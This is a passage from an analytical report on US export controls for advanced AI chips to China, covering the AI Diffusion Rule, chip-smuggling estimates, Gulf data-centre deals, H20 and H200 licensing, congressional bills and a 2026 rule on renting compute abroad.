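Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule and wanted it strengthened. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argues that Chinese buyers use shell companies in third countries, so only a worldwide licence requirement can catch them. Some of its examples are weak. It describes the smuggling of 53,000 chips worth $12 million through South Korea as a major operation, but that is about $226 a chip, far too little for an AI processor. Another example, a smuggler with a false pregnancy bump, involved ordinary Intel processors for personal computers. The Singapore case it cites, over servers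 worth $390 million, is much more relevant.

Anthropic's second argument was about America's lead over China. It expected extremely powerful AI by about 2027 and thought that the first nation to develop it would gain a decisive advantage. It cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese ones only threefold. This is evidence for restricting sales to China, which earlier rules already did. The Diffusion Rule did not change those restrictions, so it could hold China back only by reducing smuggling and limiting the foreign data centres that Chinese companies might use.

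Anthropic also warned that cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw data centres abroad. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for the industry to build enough both at home and overseas. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, since limits on foreign buyers would leave more chips for American laboratories. However, it suggested letting middle-group countries with good security earn larger allowances. It also wanted to lower the threshold below which small orders escaped review.

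Nvidia opposed the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, critics argued that the restrictions were too broad and would weaken American companies' market position, letting competitors fill the gap and catch up. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would doubt they could count on American supplies and might turn to China.

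Governments objected to being ranked. The rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members outside the top group. On the day BIS announced it, the European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Goods move freely within the EU, so separate rules for Germany and Poland are hard to enforce. This supports the Commission's complaint, but it also gives BIS a reason to worry about any member with weak controls.

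The critics and Anthropic made opposite predictions about whether buyers refused American chips could get good Chinese ones. If they can, a cap costs American companies sales and does little for security, but otherwise it works, at least for a while. BIS published no forecast of how many AI chips China could export.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Kessler told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. Kharon, a company that researches trade risks, quotes BIS as also objecting that the rule damaged relations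 with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". These objections are reasons to think the rule was burdensome and hurt diplomatic relations, but they do not show that diversion was rare.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance aimed more narrowly at China, stating that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. BIS also warned in a policy statement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) that training AI models on advanced chips could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries. Sellers might need a licence if they knew a model was for such a purpose. In 2022 BIS had justified its countrywide ban partly by arguing that sellers often could not know this.

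Older controls also stayed in force, including the licence requirement for foreign branches of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) discusses this requirement.

The Diffusion Rule itself remained in the regulations. Senator Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement counted as a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. GAO decided in 2026 that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did count, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The planned rescission was not yet a final action GAO could review, because the Commerce Department had not taken the formal steps to repeal the rule.

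### How many chips reached China

The value of any control on third countries depends on how many chips it would keep from China. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in during 2024 if China made a concerted effort.

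The estimate comes from a simulation of two routes, one in which shell companies buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers and another in which seemingly genuine cloud companies buy larger batches from manufacturers. For each route, the researchers set ranges for quantities such as the number of sellers and the chips each sells in a year, using press reports where they could. They then drew values from those ranges many times and combined the results, weighting each route by its probability.

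Confirmed cases account for far fewer chips. The three largest that Grunewald and Fist describe were worth $120 million, $103 million and $390 million, and the last was still before a Singapore court. The $120 million case involved 2,400 H100s in servers, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, all three cases come to about 12,000 chips, near the bottom of the range. Any higher figure relies on inferring undetected smuggling, which is reasonable in principle because successful smugglers avoid notice.

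Online advertisements provided a cross-check. The researchers found 57 Chinese listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock had on average about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

This agrees fairly well with the simulation, but that may be luck. Stock figures came from only one of the three websites, some listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have advertised the same chips. But larger deals probably never appeared online. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

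They also point out that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, more than the region's small AI industry seemed to need. Nvidia has explained that many customers use Singapore for invoicing and have the goods shipped elsewhere, so the figure is weak evidence of smuggling.

The paper sometimes expresses more certainty than its model supports. At one point it says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, although its range starts at 10,000. Elsewhere it says, more carefully, that a total above 100,000 is more likely than not, which fits the results better.

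Later figures are in dollars and measure different things:

| Source | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | Simulation |
| Financial Times, July 2025 | Three months in 2025 | At least $1 billion in Nvidia chips | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews |
| US Justice Department, December 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | One criminal investigation |

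The newspaper's total is evidence that smuggling was worth billions of dollars a year. The Justice Department's figure is a minimum for one network and cannot be used to estimate total smuggling without knowing how many networks there are.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. If the share was near 1%, a worldwide licence system would be a lot of trouble for little gain, but if it was near 40%, smuggling would be one of China's main sources of compute. TSMC's work for Huawei may have mattered more than smuggling. By their estimate, TSMC supplied enough silicon for 750,000 to 1.1 million finished Ascend chips, at least five times the median number of smuggled chips, though each Ascend was less powerful than an H100.

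These figures don't measure how many chips reached the Chinese military. They are most useful for judging the technology lead, because any Chinese buyer matters for that, whether military or civilian. Better figures would require more inspections, but BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia.

### The Gulf deals

President Trump arrived in the Gulf on the day BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. His visit brought announcements of large AI projects with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both in the rule's middle group. The Emirati technology company G42 would build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and American companies would operate data centres there. Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Nvidia also agreed to supply chips to Humain,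 a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

One year's imports under the UAE draft would be ten times the three-year national cap. But the Diffusion Rule also allowed large sales by other routes. A validated Emirati company could have built up the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, and American cloud companies could have added their own data centres within the 7% limit. The Trump administration's bigger change was to replace published limits and security standards with terms negotiated country by country.

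G42's links with China were the best-known concern. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American intelligence officials had warned about the company's work with Huawei and other Chinese firms, and feared that it could pass on American technology. In January 2024, the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, which denied the allegations. G42 then said it had sold its investments in China, and it agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under a security agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

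Those steps lower the risk from the company's equipment and investments. They reveal less about personal contacts or what G42 had already shared, and the intelligence behind the warnings is mostly secret. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether G42 was a serious channel to China or merely a company that had bought from the same suppliers as many others in the Gulf.

The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish an estimate of the remaining risk.

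David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that physical diversion from such sites would be easy to detect, because server racks weigh tons and an inspector can count them. This is persuasive for a permanent campus with American operators, unlike the resellers and short-lived companies involved in most of the smuggling cases that Grunewald and Fist describe. But counting racks does not reveal who is using them over the internet, so a Chinese customer could benefit even if no chips were moved.

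The location of the data centres raised a separate problem. Anthropic objected that chips and grid equipment were in short supply. The UAE agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. This would help if a lack of money were holding back construction in the United States, but it would not address the shortages Anthropic described.

Supporters of the deals also warned that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China. In 2025 China could hardly have met that demand. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for Chinese customers. That total is less than half of what the UAE alone would import each year under the draft. The warning was more plausible for later years, when Huawei expected to make more chips. A government that accepted it would need to estimate how long Gulf buyers would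 wait for American chips and how soon Huawei would have enough to export.

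## The H20 and H200: deciding which chips China may buy

The Gulf deals depended partly on how soon Huawei could supply the buyers Washington refused. When the US refuses to sell chips to Chinese companies, it can leave them short of compute or send them to Chinese chipmakers. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, and then opened the way to sales of the much stronger H200.

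### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. The chip has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9. The controls covered data-centre chips of that density only if their TPP was at least 2,400, so Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence or a notification.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China after all, and that the requirement would last indefinitely. MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025), a summary of Nvidia's stock-market filing, gives the government's reason as the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on the chips.

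That reason does not fit the H20 very well if the worry was weapons design, because the H20 is very slow at the 64-bit arithmetic that weapons simulations often need. It would take about 100,000 H20s to reach the 64-bit threshold in BIS's definition of a supercomputer. But the definition also has a 32-bit threshold, which about 4,500 H20s would reach. Large commercial AI clusters are at least that big.

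The public evidence at the time also concerned commercial clusters. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, quotes a group that accused Tencent of installing H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer controls. The group thought DeepSeek's machine probably breached those controls too. If the group was right, BIS had good reason to enforce its rules, but both examples are more relevant to China's AI industry than to its weapons laboratories.

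In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences for the H20. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. He had first asked for 20%. The government published no regulation setting out the payment, and the payment's legality was doubtful because the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for an export licence.

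Officials gave several reasons for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected it to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets. He also said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Trump called the chip obsolete and said China already had an equivalent.

Only Trump's last point, about foreign availability, bears directly on military risk. Huawei did make chips at least as fast as the H20, but Kessler forecast that it would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Reuters reported Nvidia had in stock. A military laboratory that needed a few hundred chips could probably have got them from Huawei, but Huawei could not have supplied all of China's internet companies. The availability argument is therefore fairly good if the aim is to prevent military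 use, but weak if the aim is to preserve a technology lead.

The government did not publish an estimate of either effect, or explain why the supercomputer risk had become acceptable in three months. As far as the public record shows, only the trade negotiation had changed. Nvidia still sold few H20s, because Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

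### Calculation speed and memory speed

TPP does not include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor, although it has more and faster memory.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
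| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| 64-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | about 1 | 67 | 67 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 57 | 48 | 69 |

The last row is a calculation for a language model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token the chip must read all 70 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes the H20

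70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds.

That allows about 57 tokens a second. Each token requires about 140 billion operations, which take the H20 less than a thirtieth of the total time per token, so a faster processor would hardly help.

During training, the chip reads the weights once and applies them to thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time calculating. For this work, an H200 can replace 6.7 H20s. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank, similarly puts the H20's computing power at about a sixth of the H200's.

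The H100 is therefore much better than the H20 for training but slower at running this model for one user. The H20 loses its speed advantage when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. On these figures, the H100 becomes faster at about 44 simultaneous users. Long conversations would raise that number, because the chip must also repeatedly read what each user and the model have already written.

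The H200 is only slightly better than the H20 for a military unit running one model in its own building, but for a company training its next model, one H200 does the work of almost seven H20s. Selling China H20s but not H200s would therefore do more to hold back Chinese AI developers than to keep the PLA from using existing models.

The H200 is also more worrying than the H20 under the government's April 2025 reasoning, because it takes fewer H200s to build a supercomputer as BIS defines one.

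### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), this easing came after an October summit at which Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed chip purchases. BIS turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later.

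The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Those limits seem to have been set around chips already on the market, as the 4,800 threshold was in 2022. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X falls just within the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

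BIS said the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), quotes Kessler as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In explaining the rule, BIS did not estimate what H200s would do for China's armed forces or mention the supercomputer risk that had been the reason for restricting the H20. As in 2022, it did estimate the paperwork, expecting 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work, although at its own figure of 29.7 minutes per application the total would be 49.5 hours.

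The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions an application must meet to get case-by-case review. The table groups them by their main aim.

| Condition | Aim |
|---|---|
| The chip is below both limits and already on sale in the United States | Technology lead |
| Exports delay no American order and take no factory capacity from American customers | Technology lead |
| China and Macau receive at most half as much computing power from the product as American customers | Technology lead |
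| An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment in the United States | Technology lead and revenue |
| No military, military-intelligence or blacklisted party receives the chips or uses them remotely | Military use |
| The buyer screens its customers and secures its building | Military use |
| The exporter lists remote users from China and seven other places | Military use |
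| Companies that rent out the chips keep models trained on them from undisclosed or prohibited users | Military use |

None of the conditions serves the aim of slowing AI as a whole, and the supply conditions protect American developers' access to every chip they order.

### What the conditions can achieve

The supply conditions originated in the GAIN AI Act, a bill sponsored by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana that would have given American companies priority in buying advanced chips. It passed the Senate in 2025 but did not become law, and BIS put its main idea into the January rule, according to Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). American demand for the H200 may not limit exports much, since Tang and Tran write that American data centres are already retiring the chip. The condition on factory capacity could matter more, because Nvidia's newer chips need similar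 production lines.

The 50% cap is generous. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. A million H200s is twenty times the basic national cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland over three years.

BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. This is a much weaker standard than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible". The cap limits Chinese purchases of a chip to half of American purchases of the same chip. It does not measure the lead, because it leaves out Blackwell chips in the United States and Huawei chips in China. It still blocks chips designed only for the Chinese market, because they have no American sales.

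Testing the chips in the United States has a modest security benefit. It can catch an exporter who ships a better chip than the licence allows, but a laboratory in Taiwan, where the chips are made, could do the same. Requiring US testing makes more sense as a way to collect money. In January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. H200s sent to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial, so a seller who wants case-by-case review has to bring them through American customs. An import tariff may also avoid the ban on licence fees.

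The military-use conditions are the most ambitious part of the rule. They cover remote users and trained models as well as chips, so they address the risk that a company will develop a model for civilian customers and then pass it to the PLA. But a company that rents out computing power and publishes models for anyone to download, as Alibaba does, could hardly keep a promise that the PLA won't use them. DeepSeek also publishes models.

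Enforcement would be difficult even for models that stay private. Tang and Tran point out that companies in China can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits. Inspections would help little because, as in the Gulf, counting chips does not reveal who is using them.

### The case for selling

Supporters of sales make three main arguments. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, which keeps China dependent on American technology. Sales also bring in revenue that companies can spend on research. Finally, sales take away customers that Chinese chipmakers need to improve.

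Jensen Huang made a general version of the first argument to the Senate Banking Committee in December. He said that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology, and that Americans should have the best chips first and in the largest numbers (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He has long argued that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025).

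This is an argument about the technology lead, and it resembles the White House's defence of computer sales in 1999. The behaviour of Chinese buyers gives it some support, including that of the laboratories that still rely on CUDA and the internet companies that ordered RTX cards in 2026. If Beijing has to discourage companies from buying American chips, that also suggests many would prefer them.

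Whether H200 sales slow Chinese chipmakers depends on what the H200s replace. If a company would otherwise have bought a Huawei chip, Huawei loses a sale. But if Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, the H200 adds to China's total compute without reducing Huawei's sales. Kessler's 2025 forecast and the production estimate that Tang and Tran cite both suggest that Chinese chips were scarce, so most H200s would have added to China's compute in the short run. Sales could still harm Huawei by giving programmers less reason to learn its software, but that effect would take years to appear.

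China's government can weaken even that effect. According to Tang and Tran, the government has reportedly approved some foreign chips only for companies that also buy a minimum share of Chinese ones, under a "70:30" ratio. If this means seventy Chinese chips for every thirty foreign ones, a company that wants 30,000 H200s must also order 70,000 chips from Huawei or other Chinese chipmakers, so the American sale would guarantee business for the companies it was meant to hold back.

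Tang and Tran conclude that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but do not appear to be changing China's push to replace American chips. They think the imports may serve as a "temporary bridge" while domestic production grows. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a more hawkish position. It describes the purchases as a reversible measure that gives China's own industry more time.

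Washington would also have difficulty using dependence as leverage, because leverage requires a credible threat to stop sales, and that threat gives China a reason to avoid becoming dependent. The sudden H20 restriction of April 2025 showed Chinese companies planning data centres the danger of depending on American chips. Tang and Tran similarly argue that monitoring can push China toward its own chips and so shorten the period in which American companies have influence.

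The revenue argument for selling chips to China is weaker while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell most of what it makes to other customers and so loses little revenue when it can't sell a current chip to China. Selling an older chip that American customers no longer want would bring in revenue that Nvidia would not otherwise get. The government's 25% share does not affect military risk, because a weapons laboratory can do the same work with a chip whether or not the seller has paid a tariff on it.

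### From "very few shipments" to $2.4 billion

The first months of 2026 gave little support to either side's predictions. On the day BIS announced the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted David Sacks's remark that China was "rejecting" the H200. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the government granted licences in May but Nvidia found little interest in them. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

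Kessler testified to Congress on 14 July. By FDD's account, he confirmed that Chinese buyers had received "a small quantity of chips" and said there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences. He said BIS had screened buyers for national-security risks, refused some orders and required buyers to accept inspections. He did not say how the screening worked or whether any inspection had taken place.

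This testimony is more useful for assessing the technology lead than for assessing military use. A small total limits how much China's AI industry can gain. But "few" compared with licences for hundreds of thousands of chips could still mean thousands, which would be plenty for a military laboratory. To judge the military risk, Congress would have to know who received the chips.

FDD's argument that even limited sales pose a serious risk has the same gap. FDD notes that the reported buyers include Alibaba, which is on the Pentagon's list, and warns that the PLA may use the chips directly. That is possible, but FDD does not cite a case in which a licensed H200 reached the PLA or estimate how many might.

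Licensed Hopper sales soon rose, reaching $2.4 billion in the third quarter. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the US government had approved for China by November. The low sales earlier in the year evidently did not reflect a lasting lack of demand, and the increase fits Tang and Tran's description of a Chinese government that lets in foreign chips when they are useful. By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

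The evidence from 2026 counts against the claim that sales would quickly make China more dependent, but it is too early to judge the effect on Chinese chipmakers. The evidence on military risk is also weak because nobody has published a count of where the licensed chips went. Tang and Tran ask a more basic question, whether the controls are meant to cap China's capability, slow its progress or only influence how it develops. The same 80,000 chips can count as a commercial success or a security failure, depending on the answer.

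### What Congress would require

Senators introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (AIP's FYI, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*, 2026) on 30 April 2026. In July, the Act's main sponsor, Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

Banks's summary describes these main requirements:

- a ban of 18 months on exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern
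- a separate licence for each export of other advanced AI chips to those countries, with no blanket approvals
- a certification to Congress, before Commerce licenses less advanced AI chips, that the exports will not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break the rules on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties gain remote access
- a government strategy for winning the AI race against China

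The Act would put much of the January rule into law, so H200 sales could continue under licence. Faisal adds that Congress would have 30 days to block a licence.

Two of the four certifications on Banks's list concern American supply, and two concern compliance. None is an estimate of how much the chips would add to China's military strength, even though the Act's name includes the word "weaponizable". Section 1211, the 1997 law on computer exports, did require an assessment of military effects. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, members of Congress could block a sale within 30 days, but they would have to request such an assessment separately.

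Supporters of the Act rarely distinguish between the military-use and technology-lead aims. Banks says the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority". Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by describing a race "to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix. A separate military estimate matters less if the race does decide military superiority, but such an estimate would test that assumption.

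On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the defence bill that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them it would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The chip measures had gained support after lawmakers looked into smuggling and Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, rather than after any new published estimate of the military risk.

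Lutnick, whose department approved the H200 sales, may soon have to explain them to the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the committee has authorised a subpoena if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

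## Renting computing power: the November 2026 rule on remote access

A company can use chips it doesn't own by renting them by the hour from a cloud provider, which keeps them in its own data centres and lets customers send programs and data over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company barred by export controls from buying one of Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on one abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

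Before the rule, renting computing power was generally legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly held that a foreign customer who ran a program on an American server without downloading it had not received an export. The 2009 decision predated the training of large language models on rented chips.

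### Renting compared with owning

A customer who rents chips can train an AI model almost as well as one who owns them. The customer runs the same software on the same chips and can download the finished model's weights. The supplier can stop a training run by cutting off the service, but it cannot take back a model the customer has already downloaded.

| | Chips owned in China | Chips rented in a third country |
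|---|---|---|
| Ending access | The seller cannot recall them | The supplier can limit or stop the service |
| Measuring use | Hard without a visit | The supplier knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long |
| Identifying the user | An inspector can check who holds the chips | The supplier sees an account, which may belong to an intermediary |
| Secret data | Can stay in the owner's building | Must go to a foreign building |

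The last row probably matters most for military work. A navy that wanted to train a submarine detector on rented chips would have to send its sound recordings to a data centre whose owner depends on American suppliers. Renting would be safer for work that involves no secrets, such as adapting a published model to public documents. Commercial AI developers have fewer such worries, so renting abroad is likely to help them more than it helps weapons laboratories.

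Renting also weakens one of the better arguments for the 2022 ban, that officials should refuse sales by default because nobody can recall a chip. An official could allow a rental and end it when something looked wrong, but somebody would have to notice the problem first. A supplier can see that a customer has kept 500 chips busy for three months, which suggests training, but training a translation model can look much the same as training a model for planning missile strikes. The customer can also switch from one to the other overnight. A supplier that rents out chips knows more about how much compute a customer uses than one that sells them, but it is no better able to estimate the share that serves the military.

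### What the rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released it. It restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out. Because it does not declare renting to be an export, part of the 2009 opinion still stands.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 such countries in early 2025, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials judge applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial for Chinese buyers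 of Nvidia's newest chips.

The requirement also applies if the chips' use changes later. A Malaysian operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before renting a Chinese company more computing power than the threshold. Operators that were already doing so must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions would be serious for a business that has to keep buying new chips.

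Suppliers therefore have to find out who owns a customer and how much compute it uses, but usually not what the compute is for. This avoids the problem BIS described in 2022, when it argued that sellers could not tell military buyers from civilian ones. It also means the rule restricts a Chinese drug-discovery company in the same way as a military contractor.

The rule's one exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that they "do not pose the same national security threat", a rare official judgement that a particular use of AI chips is safe enough to allow. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the rule's own list of harms, which includes disinformation, since a social network's recommender decides which posts people see. A supplier must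 also have some way of knowing that a customer is using the chips for a recommender and not to train a general model.

### What 760 chips can do

The threshold converts into H100s as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Under this provision, a data centre could rent about 760 H100s, or a few hundred of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, to Chinese companies without a licence. If each H100 achieves 40% of its peak 16-bit speed in training, as Grunewald and Fist assumed, 758 of them would together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²² a day.

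| Task | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model of the size the Diffusion Rule treated as dangerous | 10²⁶ operations | 10.6 years |
| Repeat the final training of DeepSeek's V3 model | 2.79 million chip-hours | 153 days |
| Train the imaginary warship-finding model, with chips busy three-quarters of the time | 720,000 chip-hours | 53 days |

The second row uses the figure DeepSeek published in 2024 for training V3 on H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. The figure excludes the experiments before the final run. V3 was one of the best openly published models of its day, so a patient company with skilled staff could train a very useful model below the threshold, though not one of the largest models in any reasonable time.

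Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits on a single H100. If each chip served only ten people at once, 758 chips could serve more than 7,500. That would be plenty for an intelligence agency's analysts or a large team of programmers writing malicious code.

The threshold is also far above most of the military orders in the public record. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, about 2% of the threshold. In April 2026, an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University rented 24 A100s, or 1%. Older controls on military users can still apply to small rentals, but only if the supplier knows enough about the customer. The new threshold mostly applies to companies that train or run AI on a commercial scale.

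In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the target as a level of computing power usable for "training or running of advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's official term for AI.) That description fits a wide range of thresholds, since a few chips can be enough to run a model but 758 are far too few to train one of the largest. The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that a single buyer could receive under the former exemption for small orders.

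The limit applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked" ones that share work as a unit. A customer could exceed it in total by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Training one large model that way would be difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, which also limited clusters in the 1990s. But the work of running a model for many separate users is easy to divide among sites, so the rule restricts training more effectively than use.

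### The harm and the official authors

The term "Super Intelligence" (SI) makes the rule sound more dramatic than it is. Most writing about AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human abilities, but under the rule an "advanced SI" chip can be an H100 from 2022. The term does not mean that officials have found anyone close to building a superintelligent weapon.

BIS reasons that large amounts of compute can train and run advanced models, that those models can support military and intelligence work, and that this work could threaten the United States. The harms it lists include "algorithmic theft" and targeted disruption of computer networks, as well as the weapons and espionage mentioned in earlier rules. The first claim is well established. The second is plausible, and the PLA's requests for DeepSeek models are some evidence for it. But BIS did not estimate how large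 or likely these harms are, so readers cannot tell how much the threat to the United States depends on compute rented abroad.

The same preamble states that the restrictions will make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. That would serve the aim of keeping a technology lead even if none of the companies ever worked for the PLA. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomes both effects, saying the rule will help keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect "America's lead in the AI race".

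BIS attributed the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS will have to process the licences. Its statement does not mention the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department, which would normally judge the military value of an export. These agencies may have contributed through the National Security Council, but outsiders cannot tell who, if anyone, estimated the military risk.

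### Megaspeed

The rule came out during a dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips. The Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) traces the company to a Chinese video game developer's overseas arm, incorporated in Singapore in 2015. It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares went to a company in the British Virgin Islands. By that November, an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman held the shares. During 2024, Megaspeed's total assets grew about ninetyfold, to almost $3 billion. If those assets were all AI servers costing $50,000 per chip, Megaspeed would have about 60,000 chips, nearly eighty times the new threshold.

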